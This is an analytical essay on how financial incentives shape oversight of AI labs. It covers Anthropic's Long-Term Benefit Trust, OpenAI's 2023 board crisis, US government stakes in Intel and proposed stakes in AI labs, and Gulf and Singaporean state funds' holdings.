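Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic has said they do so "in consultation with" the company. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original five. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees in October 2026 as the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty.

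Anthropic says that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. In 2023 it described them as "financially disinterested" but did not define the term. The definition matters less for small indirect holdings than for some other financial ties. Index funds will probably buy Anthropic's shares now that it is listed, but a trustee with $1 million in a fund that put 2% of its money into Anthropic would have only $20,000 at stake. A trustee who ran an organisation and hoped that Anthropic's founders would make a large donation to it would have a far stronger reason to please them, and a ban on equity alone would not cover that interest.

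Pay could also create a financial tie to the company, as it can for an outside evaluator who hopes to be hired again. The 2023 description does not state what trustees earn or who pays them.

The description also applies the disinterest rule to the trustees but not to the directors they appoint. Anthropic notes there that companies often pay directors in stock to align their interests with those of stockholders. If Anthropic does this, a trustee who would lose nothing from a delay has to rely on directors who would lose money. A safety-minded trustee could still replace those directors, but would first need to know that the share price had influenced their decisions.

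### Who can overrule the Trust

From the start, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Critics saw this as a serious weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the Trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that its unpublished terms could easily leave it unable to do so. The post also quotes the Trust's lawyers as saying that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders that have held enough stock for long enough. Those are the parties most likely to object if the trustees did something expensive.

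Anthropic's defence is that the Trust is an experiment. It reasoned that few people design such a body correctly on the first attempt, and that trustees whom nobody could overrule might do great damage through bad judgment. The company therefore let a supermajority overrule the trustees, and made the required supermajority rise as the Trust gained power. This is a reasonable safeguard against a reckless trustee, but it could be used just as easily to overrule a trustee who was right.

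How hard it would be to use depends on the voting thresholds, which the 2023 description left out. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the company's charter, obtained from the State of Delaware, contains the thresholds, and it treats the absence of anything worse as slightly reassuring. The rules later changed, and under the version that loops read in autumn 2026, converting Class T stock into ordinary shares requires the Trust's agreement. Loops inferred that any way of dissolving the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement to which the Trust is a party was not public either, and might limit whom the Trust can appoint.

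The listing moved power from outside investors to insiders. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard Law paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. After the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees joined them. Public investors have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot outvote the founders even if they object to a delay.

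This protects the trustees from a hostile fund manager but leaves them exposed to people with far more at stake. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price of $83. A 10% fall in the price would cost each of them about $2 billion. Because the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, about $400 million of that loss would come out of their own wealth and the rest out of their giving. They may well accept such a loss to prevent a catastrophe. They started the company with the stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, and the structure now depends heavily on their continued commitment to that purpose.

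The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders left in their joint company, but the Trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trustees to effectively run Anthropic once enough founders leave, so their independence may matter most then.

### The Trust's record

Most of the Trust's known acts are appointments to Anthropic's board. It appointed the software executive Jay Kreps and later the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. After Kreps, it also appointed the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to loops, who deduced this by elimination. In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that his appointment gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority.

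The Trust's majority lasted a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally breaks a tie. The Trust had the right to control the board, but it left the deciding vote with the company's management for at least four months. The trustees may have been looking for the right person, but loops urged them to hurry, and the vacancy could have changed the outcome of a dispute over a model's release in those months.

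The Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed Anthropic's management. Anthropic never expected it to act often. In 2023, the company wrote that commercial success and public benefit usually go together, and that the Trust was mainly for extreme events and long-range issues, such as whether leaders have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks. The lack of public action may therefore mean that the Trust is working as intended. The trustees may also influence the company through private advice, which would leave little public record.

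Mowshowitz was less satisfied, and wrote that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Lichtenberg's short biographies of the current trustees support his view, since they mention work in health, security, economics and physics but none in AI safety. Two of the Trust's appointees, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Both have run large organisations, and Narasimhan, as a drug company's chief executive, has experience of waiting for safety trials. Neither is an AI specialist, so they are likely to depend on Anthropic's staff for technical judgments.

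According to the same report, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust controls most board seats, and so exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Its governance was supposed to make managers answer to people without a stake, but here the Trust's control of the board exempted the company from an ordinary check on managers. Anthropic has not described the committee as having any power over the Trust's own choices, which limits the damage.

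### Altman's dismissal and return

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in that arm at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The nonprofit's claim on profits was remote, and most directors would never receive any of that money.

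By November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley were independent and held no equity. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Their public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

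The investors and employees who held shares had no vote on the nonprofit's directors. But many of them could leave, and the company's value depended on their staying.

Employees had an unusually large sum at stake that week. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Because of the board's decision, an employee with $3 million of shares might be unable to sell them to buy a house or fund a retirement, and might be left with shares in a company that could soon have no staff.

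Microsoft then removed most of the risk for employees who rebelled. Late on Sunday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there. By Monday most of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, so the board faced losing nearly everyone who knew how to build OpenAI's models. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and a senior Microsoft executive soon promised to match their pay.

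Sutskever also signed the letter, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and had never intended to harm OpenAI. Of the four directors who had voted against Altman, he was the only one who held equity, which he had as an employee, and the only one who changed sides. That fits the theory that money decides such contests, but it is a single case, and Sutskever had also just watched his colleagues turn against a decision he had helped to make.

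Late on 21 November, the company announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. The employee share sale later went ahead.

### Money or silence

Writing in *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded from these events that self-governance cannot "reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for government regulation. On this reading, the rule against equity worked inside the boardroom, where three people with nothing to gain made an expensive decision, but it could not protect that decision from people outside who stood to lose money and could leave the company without staff.

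The other reading is that the board was at fault. OpenAI commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but hastily, without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They had not expected to destabilise the company. The review found a breakdown of trust and no dispute about product safety or the pace of development. Emmett Shear, whom the board had made interim chief executive that weekend, had likewise said that the board did not dismiss Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

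Sworn evidence in *Musk v. Altman* supports much of this criticism. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever conceded that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He testified that he had not expected employees to cheer or to feel strongly either way.

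The board knew that a share sale was pending. If the four directors had planned for the staff's financial interests, they might have waited until the sale closed to replace the chief executive, or arranged beforehand for the sale to continue under a new one. Either step would have given staff one less reason to sign the letter.

The deposition also shows that the directors argued their case badly once the revolt had started. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. In principle she may have been right, because a nonprofit whose duty is to humanity should be willing to let its company fail rather than do serious harm. But the board had not told employees what harm Altman's leadership would do, so they had no reason to accept the loss of the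 company.

Toner gave more reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had on several occasions given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If the directors had explained this on the first day, some employees would probably have hesitated, but it is harder to believe that most would have. They knew Altman and liked working for him, and his removal threatened their savings and their jobs. Because they had both personal and financial reasons to want him back, no record can show how much each mattered.

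The two readings are compatible. Hundreds of people had a strong reason to resist because they held shares, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The board needed a persuasive public case to withstand that much pressure, and it did not have one ready. A better explanation might have been enough if the decision had concerned an imminent danger that employees could see threatened them too, but even a well-prepared board might have lost when defending a precaution against something uncertain and distant.

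### The Trust under the same pressure

Anthropic's trustees have some protection that OpenAI's directors lacked. They do not run the company, so they could replace a director without immediately disrupting its daily work. No trustee holds shares in the company, whereas Sutskever held shares in OpenAI while he sat on its board. But if Mowshowitz is right, founders and employees who disliked the trustees' decision could overrule it by a vote, without needing to threaten to resign.

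The trustees would also have to consider the company's suppliers. Google and Broadcom provide Anthropic with computing equipment and financing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they also bought shares at the time of the listing, Google for about $10 billion and Broadcom for about $1 billion. Neither gained ordinary control over the board, but Microsoft had influence at OpenAI in 2023 without a board seat because it could offer money, computers and jobs.

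Anthropic raised about $117 billion from the listing, on top of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it already had. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. With that cash, the company could survive a delayed model, but it could not meet those commitments for long without growing revenue or new investment. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, also expects the listing to put more pressure on the company's structure.

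A trustee who wanted Anthropic to give up a profitable model would therefore need the founders, or at least many employees, to agree that the danger justified losing the money. Owning no shares would make it easier for the trustee to reach that view, but the founders and employees would still own shares.

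## The US government as shareholder in chipmakers and AI labs

The US government has more power over AI developers than any trustee or safety committee, because it can order a company not to release a model, even if its founders and employees disagree. Until recently it seldom owned shares in the companies it regulated. In 2025 it became a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel and claimed a percentage of other chipmakers' sales to China. Officials have since discussed the government taking shares in AI labs.

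### The Intel deal

On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department 9.9% of the company in return for $8.9 billion that the government had already promised it. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), $5.7 billion came from a grant under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the armed forces. Congress passed no law authorising the purchase, and Intel warned investors that Congress or the courts might find the deal unauthorised. The agreement sets no date for the government to sell its shares.

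The government paid about $20.47 a share for its Intel stock, less than the market price. A year later, Intel sold new shares at $95 each, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). At that price, the government's full holding of 433 million shares would be worth about $41 billion, although it receives 159 million of them only as it pays out the Secure Enclave money.

The Commerce Department gave up some of its power to supervise Intel in exchange for a financial stake in the company. The agreement cancels Intel's obligations under the factory grant as far as the law allows, except those tied to Secure Enclave. Officials can withhold grant money until a company meets the grant's conditions, but they lose that power once they have paid in full. The conditions on Intel's grant had little to do with public safety.

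The government's Intel shares carry votes, but Commerce must normally cast them as Intel's board recommends. One of the exceptions is broad and lets Commerce vote as it likes on anything that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. Commerce has no seat on the board and no right to inside information. Days before the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that the government would hold non-voting shares and had no intention of meddling in Intel's business, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

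The Commerce Department could not sell any of its Intel shares in the first year, but it can now sell them through broad public offerings. Intel registered the shares for resale in September 2025, as the agreement required, and noted that the government would not necessarily sell them.

Intel is the largest of these investments. By June 2026 the government had invested directly in at least ten companies, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The Defense Department, for example, is the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only rare earth mine in the United States.

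### A share of chip sales to China

The government has claimed some of the income of Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, though it owns no part of either company. American companies need a licence from Commerce to sell advanced chips to China, because the chips could help the Chinese armed forces. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, and the government agreed to license the sales. That December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 chip there if the government received 25%.

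These payments were legally doubtful from the start. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. Later in August 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a regulation to put the 15% into effect. In January 2026 Trump turned the 25% into a tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The H200 is made in Taiwan, and Commerce's new export rules required the chips to be tested in the United States before going on to China, so Nvidia would owe the tariff when they entered the US. An import tariff is easier to defend in court than a charge on exports, but it has much the same effect on chips bound for China.

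The payments work like royalties. If Nvidia sent $10 billion of H200s to China by this route, the government would collect roughly $2.5 billion, and it would lose that money by refusing the licences. The payment does not affect how dangerous the chips would be in Chinese hands. A higher price might lead Chinese companies to buy fewer chips, but officials could reduce sales without the payment by licensing fewer.

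### The Commerce Department's three roles

Commerce is a shareholder in Intel, licenses chip exports, including Intel's, and houses CAISI, the government's testing centre for AI models, where Paul Christiano advises. The administration has renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it remains part of Commerce's standards institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

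So far, Commerce does not own shares in the labs whose models the centre tests. But it partly owns Intel and also decides which chips Intel may export, which is already a conflict of interest. Those decisions affect Intel's profits, since the company made 76% of its sales outside the United States in 2024. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the think tank CSIS, gives export controls as an example of how the government's interest as an investor in one company can conflict with its duty to regulate a whole industry. Intel's rivals also have reason to worry, since refusing one of them a licence might help Intel.

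The Intel shares could also affect decisions about AI models, though less directly. Intel sells chips for data centres, so an order that slowed the leading labs might lower its share price. At $95 a share, a 1% fall would reduce the value of the government's full holding by about $410 million, 41 times the testing centre's annual budget of $10 million. There is no public evidence that this calculation has influenced any official.

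In June 2026 the government used Commerce's power over exports to restrict two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both were unavailable worldwide for most of the month. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* describes these as the first US export controls on an AI model rather than on hardware. Later in June OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, after Lutnick reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release it without approval. Foreign state funds that own shares in AI companies cannot order an American lab to switch off a model.

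### Proposals for shares in the labs

Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper recommending a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in "diversified, long-term assets", including companies that develop AI and companies that use it. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out where the fund's initial money would come from.

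Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger government stake. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The public fund holding the shares would have votes and seats on the companies' boards, Fortune (2026) reported. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and calculated that it could pay every American $1,000 a year.

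On 5 June Trump told reporters that he wanted Americans to be partners in the AI revolution. He added that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on some of the economics, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). But Trump was discussing shares that companies would hand over voluntarily, which greatly affects how much they would give.

Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go (Mueller, 2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children. The children would then own the shares, and the government would have no holding to protect. Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, through which the government might keep the shares for decades.

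In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Altman proposed that every leading American lab give the same share to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argued that Congress would have to create the fund and name an agency to hold the shares.

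Mueller reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta had received the idea coldly. As of early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic was not opposed to sharing the gains from AI, though, and in June it had published a policy framework that mentioned sovereign wealth funds and investment accounts for citizens.

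By early December neither OpenAI nor the government had announced a deal. Meanwhile, voluntary gifts had achieved part of what Bessent wanted. In November SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised one of its shares to every active Trump Account, and Elon Musk promised to match the gift (Sinkewicz, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*, 2026). Bessent said that a founder of Anthropic would soon make a large gift to the accounts (Reuters, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*, 2026).

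The reasons for investing in Intel do not apply well to the labs. CSIS argues that public investment can support industries vital to national security but too expensive or risky for private investors, and notes that Intel is the only US-based company that can make advanced chips. OpenAI has raised huge sums from private investors and would receive no money for shares it gave away. The main argument for a stake in a lab is that the public should share in the profits.

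### The ChemCo scenario

Critics worry that the government would regulate AI labs less strictly if it owned shares in them. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that the government might become less willing to make or enforce safety rules, because they could reduce the value of its investment.

*The Shareholder President*, an article in the Illinois Law Review about the Intel deal, gives a hypothetical example of how this might happen. The government buys a large stake in ChemCo, a maker of cleaning products. The shares do well, and the president cites the purchase as proof of his dealmaking skill. Six months later, a whistleblower tells the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, that ChemCo has hidden evidence that its main product causes cancer. The SEC starts to investigate, and a ChemCo executive complains to the White House.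 The president is a few months from an election and does not want the share price to crash. He tells the SEC's chairman to close the investigation or be fired, and the chairman complies.

The president in this story is protecting his reputation, so it hardly matters whether the government owns 5% of ChemCo or 50%. He also does not need to vote any shares, because he gets what he wants by threatening the regulator. A stake can therefore affect a politician's decisions even when the money is trivial to the government.

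The scenario depends on the president being able to dismiss the chairman, because a chairman who cannot be fired can continue the investigation whatever the president says. For decades Congress protected the heads of agencies like the SEC from dismissal without good cause. When *The Shareholder President* appeared, a 1935 Supreme Court precedent still formally allowed this protection, but the article predicted that the Court would soon overturn it.

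The government's AI testers never had this protection, because they work for a cabinet department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. The testing centre's director was hired in April 2026 and fired within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), and his successor resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some observers thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. But those ties would also make it easier for a White House that had promoted a stake in a lab to learn of a bad test result early and keep it from the public.

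None of this shows that a stake has weakened American regulation. The closest case may be the $80 billion agreement the government made in October 2025 with the manufacturer Westinghouse and its owners to build nuclear reactors. The government is due a share of Westinghouse's profits above a set level, and CSIS notes that it also promised to help with permits and reduce regulatory obstacles. But Trump had ordered a rapid expansion of nuclear power five months earlier, so he probably would have wanted faster permits anyway.

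In June 2026, the government had no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, and it held back new models from both within a few weeks. It is uncertain whether it would have done so as a shareholder, but the hypothetical example of the three-month delay suggests that a 5% stake alone would not have changed its decision. In that example, an overseer with a 5% stake still chose the delay unless it heavily discounted the harm to the public. A government that cared only about its own citizens would discount the harm enough to choose release if more than about three quarters of it fell on other countries.

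### Why a stake differs from a tax

The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. This has not stopped it from regulating cars, medicines or banks. A 5% stake in an AI lab would raise its claim on the lab's profits only from 21% to about 25%, so it may seem odd to worry about the extra four points.

The invented example, in which rivals gain $9 billion of the $10 billion that the developer loses from the delay, shows the flaw in this comparison. Suppose these sums are pre-tax profits and the rivals are American companies taxed at the same rate. The government still collects tax on the $9 billion, so it loses only 21% of the remaining $1 billion, or $210 million. If it also owns 5% of the delayed company, it loses 5% of that company's after-tax loss of $7.9 billion, or $395 million. The stake therefore gives the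 government almost twice as strong a reason to oppose the delay as the tax does, even though the tax rate is four times as high.

A general tax also gives the government no reason to favor one American lab over another, whereas a government that owns shares in OpenAI gains when OpenAI takes customers from Anthropic. It could protect its investment by regulating OpenAI more leniently or Anthropic more harshly, and either would be hard to prove.

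Altman's plan for every leading lab to give the government a 5% stake would reduce this problem. If one lab had to delay a model, the government would lose money on its shares in that lab but gain on its shares in the rivals that picked up the business. However, this would work only if the rivals took part. OpenAI is the only lab known to have offered, and a stake in OpenAI alone would create the strongest bias.

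The tax objection is stronger in two other situations. If the delayed lab's customers went to a Chinese company, the government would lose tax on the whole $10 billion, so it already has a large financial reason to protect American labs from foreign rivals. If a safety rule slowed all the labs at once, the government would lose money on its shares as well as tax revenue, even if it held equal stakes in every lab.

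Regulation can also affect a share price sooner and more visibly than it affects tax revenue. A share price can fall within minutes of news that a regulator has opened an investigation, while tax on a lab's future profits will arrive over many years, and few people will connect it with one regulatory decision. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Mueller that he expected AI companies to pay no ordinary dividends for a very long time, since many of them spend their profits instead. Until they pay dividends, the government can make money from a stake only by selling it, so officials would have reason to keep the price high. The White House already promotes the Intel investment as a "direct windfall for American taxpayers".

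### Votes, diversification and the public's return

Non-voting shares, one proposed way to make a government stake harmless, would do little to prevent lenient regulation. The government's power over a lab comes from the law, and it would still lose money if the share price fell. Non-voting shares are more useful for protecting a company from political interference.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government a claim on the company's profits but little control over how it operates, even if the shares carried ordinary voting rights, because the Foundation appoints the directors.

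Diversification should help much more. If a public fund kept $42.6 billion of OpenAI shares and their price fell by 10%, it would lose $4.3 billion. If it had sold most of them and kept only 2% of its money in OpenAI, the same fall would cost it about $85 million. The president would also find it harder to present a fund with thousands of investments as a personal triumph. OpenAI's paper in April recommended a diversified fund, and the Alaska Permanent Fund invests in a wide range of assets, although much of its money originally came from oil royalties. But diversification would not help until the fund sold its shares. If OpenAI gave its shares before a public listing, the government might want a high price just when investors were deciding how risky the company was.

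Shares given directly to citizens no longer appear in the government's accounts. A parent whose child has one or two SpaceX shares is unlikely to oppose a safety rule because of them. The president may care more, because the children's accounts bear his name. The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) describes them as one of the fastest-growing programmes of their kind in American history. A crash in shares that millions of families had received as gifts would embarrass him, as in the ChemCo story, though less so if the accounts held mostly other investments.

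Supporters of public ownership can reasonably say that it is worth the risk, but their argument is for giving the public money, which doesn't require making its regulator a shareholder. AI companies learned from material that millions of people wrote, and many of those people may lose work to AI. If wages fall while AI profits rise, owning some of the companies would make up for part of the loss. Congress could instead tax the labs' profits, or the fund could sell its lab shares and invest elsewhere.

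Sanders would reject that separation, because he wants the public to have power over the labs as well as income from them. He has said that public ownership would prevent a few "Big Tech oligarchs" from dictating how AI transforms human life. Directors appointed by a public fund could insist on safety tests without waiting for a regulator to discover a problem. But the fund would also have more to lose from a delay. In the invented example, an owner with 50% would release the dangerous model, because the delay would cost it $5 billion and, by its own estimate, prevent only $2.25 billion of damage. If every American received $1,000 a year from the fund, voters might punish a government that allowed the payment to shrink. The bill would therefore improve safety only if the public's representatives were willing to vote for safety measures that reduced the dividend.

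### Pressure in the other direction

A government may also use its position to pressure a company, as the US government did to obtain its Intel shares. Two weeks before the deal, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over alleged ties to China. After the deal, Trump said that Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025).

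The government can now influence at least one of Intel's major decisions, whether to sell its factories. Along with the shares, Commerce received a five-year warrant to buy another 241 million at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its own factory business falls below 51%. At $95 a share, the government would gain about $18 billion by using it, largely at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. That gives Intel's managers a reason to hesitate before selling, even though the government has no seat on their board. Intel's customers may feel pressure as well. OPB reported that some analysts wondered whether companies would buy more of Intel's chips to please the president.

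The government might press an AI lab to release a model sooner so that the United States stays ahead of China, or to remove a safeguard that an agency finds inconvenient. It might also press the lab to test its models more carefully, which would be good for safety. It could make any of these demands without owning shares, as it did when it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. A small stake would add little to this power, but the government could use the power to obtain a stake. Mueller suggested that the export controls on Anthropic might be a step toward government ownership. A company is in a poor position to refuse a request for shares when the government has just taken its best models off the market.

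A lab might also offer shares to protect itself. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NOTUS that OpenAI's talks showed how much AI companies feared scrutiny and regulation. Altman had first raised the idea more than a year before the Financial Times reported the 5% proposal. The report came six days after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, which made the proposal look like an attempt to placate the government, but the delay cannot have been his original motive. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, critics would need evidence that OpenAI expected gentler treatment in return and that it received some, and no evidence of either has come to light.

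Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the government would have a powerful incentive to rescue an AI company it partly owned, Quartz reported. The expectation of a rescue can make a company less careful even if the rescue never comes. Investors who think the government will cover part of their losses have less reason to demand caution about borrowing, or about an accident that could bankrupt the company.

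### The safeguards of 2008

The government has been a much larger shareholder before. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, it took 77.9% of the voting stock in the insurer AIG and 34% in the bank Citigroup, along with preferred shares and warrants in 707 institutions. These purchases created the same conflict between owning companies and regulating them. In response, Congress assigned several bodies to oversee the government's decisions.

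Most of the safeguards came from the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008, which *The Shareholder President* compares with the Intel deal. A Financial Stability Oversight Board reviewed how the Treasury used its powers, and a separate panel reported to Congress every 30 days. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, monitored the programme, and a special inspector general could investigate it. Congress released the money in stages. Officials also broadly agreed that they should leave business decisions to the companies and sell the shares as soon as they could.

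| | Bailouts, 2008–09 | Intel, 2025 | OpenAI's 5% proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Financial emergency | Domestic chipmaking and a return for taxpayers | A public share of AI's gains |
| Authority | Acts of Congress | Existing grant programmes; no law on the stake | May need an act of Congress |
| Length of holding | Until sale was practicable | No end date | Undecided, but the Alaska model is permanent |
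| Special oversight | Board, congressional panel, auditors and inspector general | None | Undecided |
| Business decisions | Left to the companies as a matter of policy | Commerce votes with the board, with exceptions | Undecided |

The promise to sell was probably the most important safeguard, since an investor who is leaving soon has less reason to protect a company's future profits. The government mostly kept that promise, even though it lost about $10 billion on its shares in the carmaker General Motors, according to OPB. But in 2025 it still controlled the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, in which it had taken a claim to 79.9% of the shares. Officials may find it difficult to give up a stake they intended to be temporary.

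The other safeguards had limits too. The 2008 law largely prevented courts from reviewing the government's decisions, because Congress passed it in a panic. The new bodies could not have stopped a president from calling a regulator about a company's share price, but they could have exposed the call afterwards. The regulator could also have refused to obey, since the heads of agencies such as the SEC were still protected from dismissal.

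A fund that pays dividends forever cannot sell all its investments, but it could commit to selling its shares in the labs. If Congress authorises such a fund, it could require the fund to sell each lab's shares on a fixed schedule after the lab goes public, and to put the money into a broad range of assets. A fixed schedule would also prevent officials from delaying a safety order while they waited for a better share price. Congress could require the testing centre to publish its results for every lab while the shares are being sold, and to record any contact with the White House about those results. These rules would make an improper request easier to detect, but the centre's director would still need protection from dismissal in order to refuse it.

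## State investment funds in AI companies

Congress has not created an American AI fund, but other governments' funds already own shares in American labs. Most of those governments cannot stop a lab from releasing a model, so they may influence the lab without overseeing it. The conflict of interest is more serious when a state invests in AI companies and also makes rules for them or tests their models, as France and Britain do.

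### Gulf and Singaporean holdings

Abu Dhabi's investment firm MGX has bought stakes in three leading labs: Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

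*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reported that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares after their first day of trading. At that day's closing price, the whole company was worth about $1.75 trillion. The gain cannot exceed the holding's value, so MGX must have owned more than 1.1% of Anthropic.

GIC, which invests the Singapore government's reserves, has a stake of similar size. It owned about 1% of Anthropic in October 2026 after investing more than $4.5 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). That stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price. GIC's head of technology investment said the fund would stay invested after the listing and was using its global network to help Anthropic expand, according to Chong's *'IPO and beyond'* (2026).

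The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and bought more shares in two rounds in 2026, according to Zawya. Anthropic and OpenAI both listed Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, among the investors in their 2026 funding rounds.

Saudi Arabia's main holding came through Humain, an AI company backed by the country's Public Investment Fund. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Humain put $3 billion into xAI and called itself a "significant" minority shareholder. Those shares then became SpaceX shares. Even if they had doubled in value by the time SpaceX listed at an expected $1.77 trillion, they would have made up only about a third of one percent of the company.

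| Fund | State | Known investments | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi, UAE | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Over 1.1% of Anthropic; others undisclosed |
| QIA | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI | Undisclosed |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI, now part of SpaceX | $3bn invested |
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic | About 1% |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic, OpenAI | Undisclosed |

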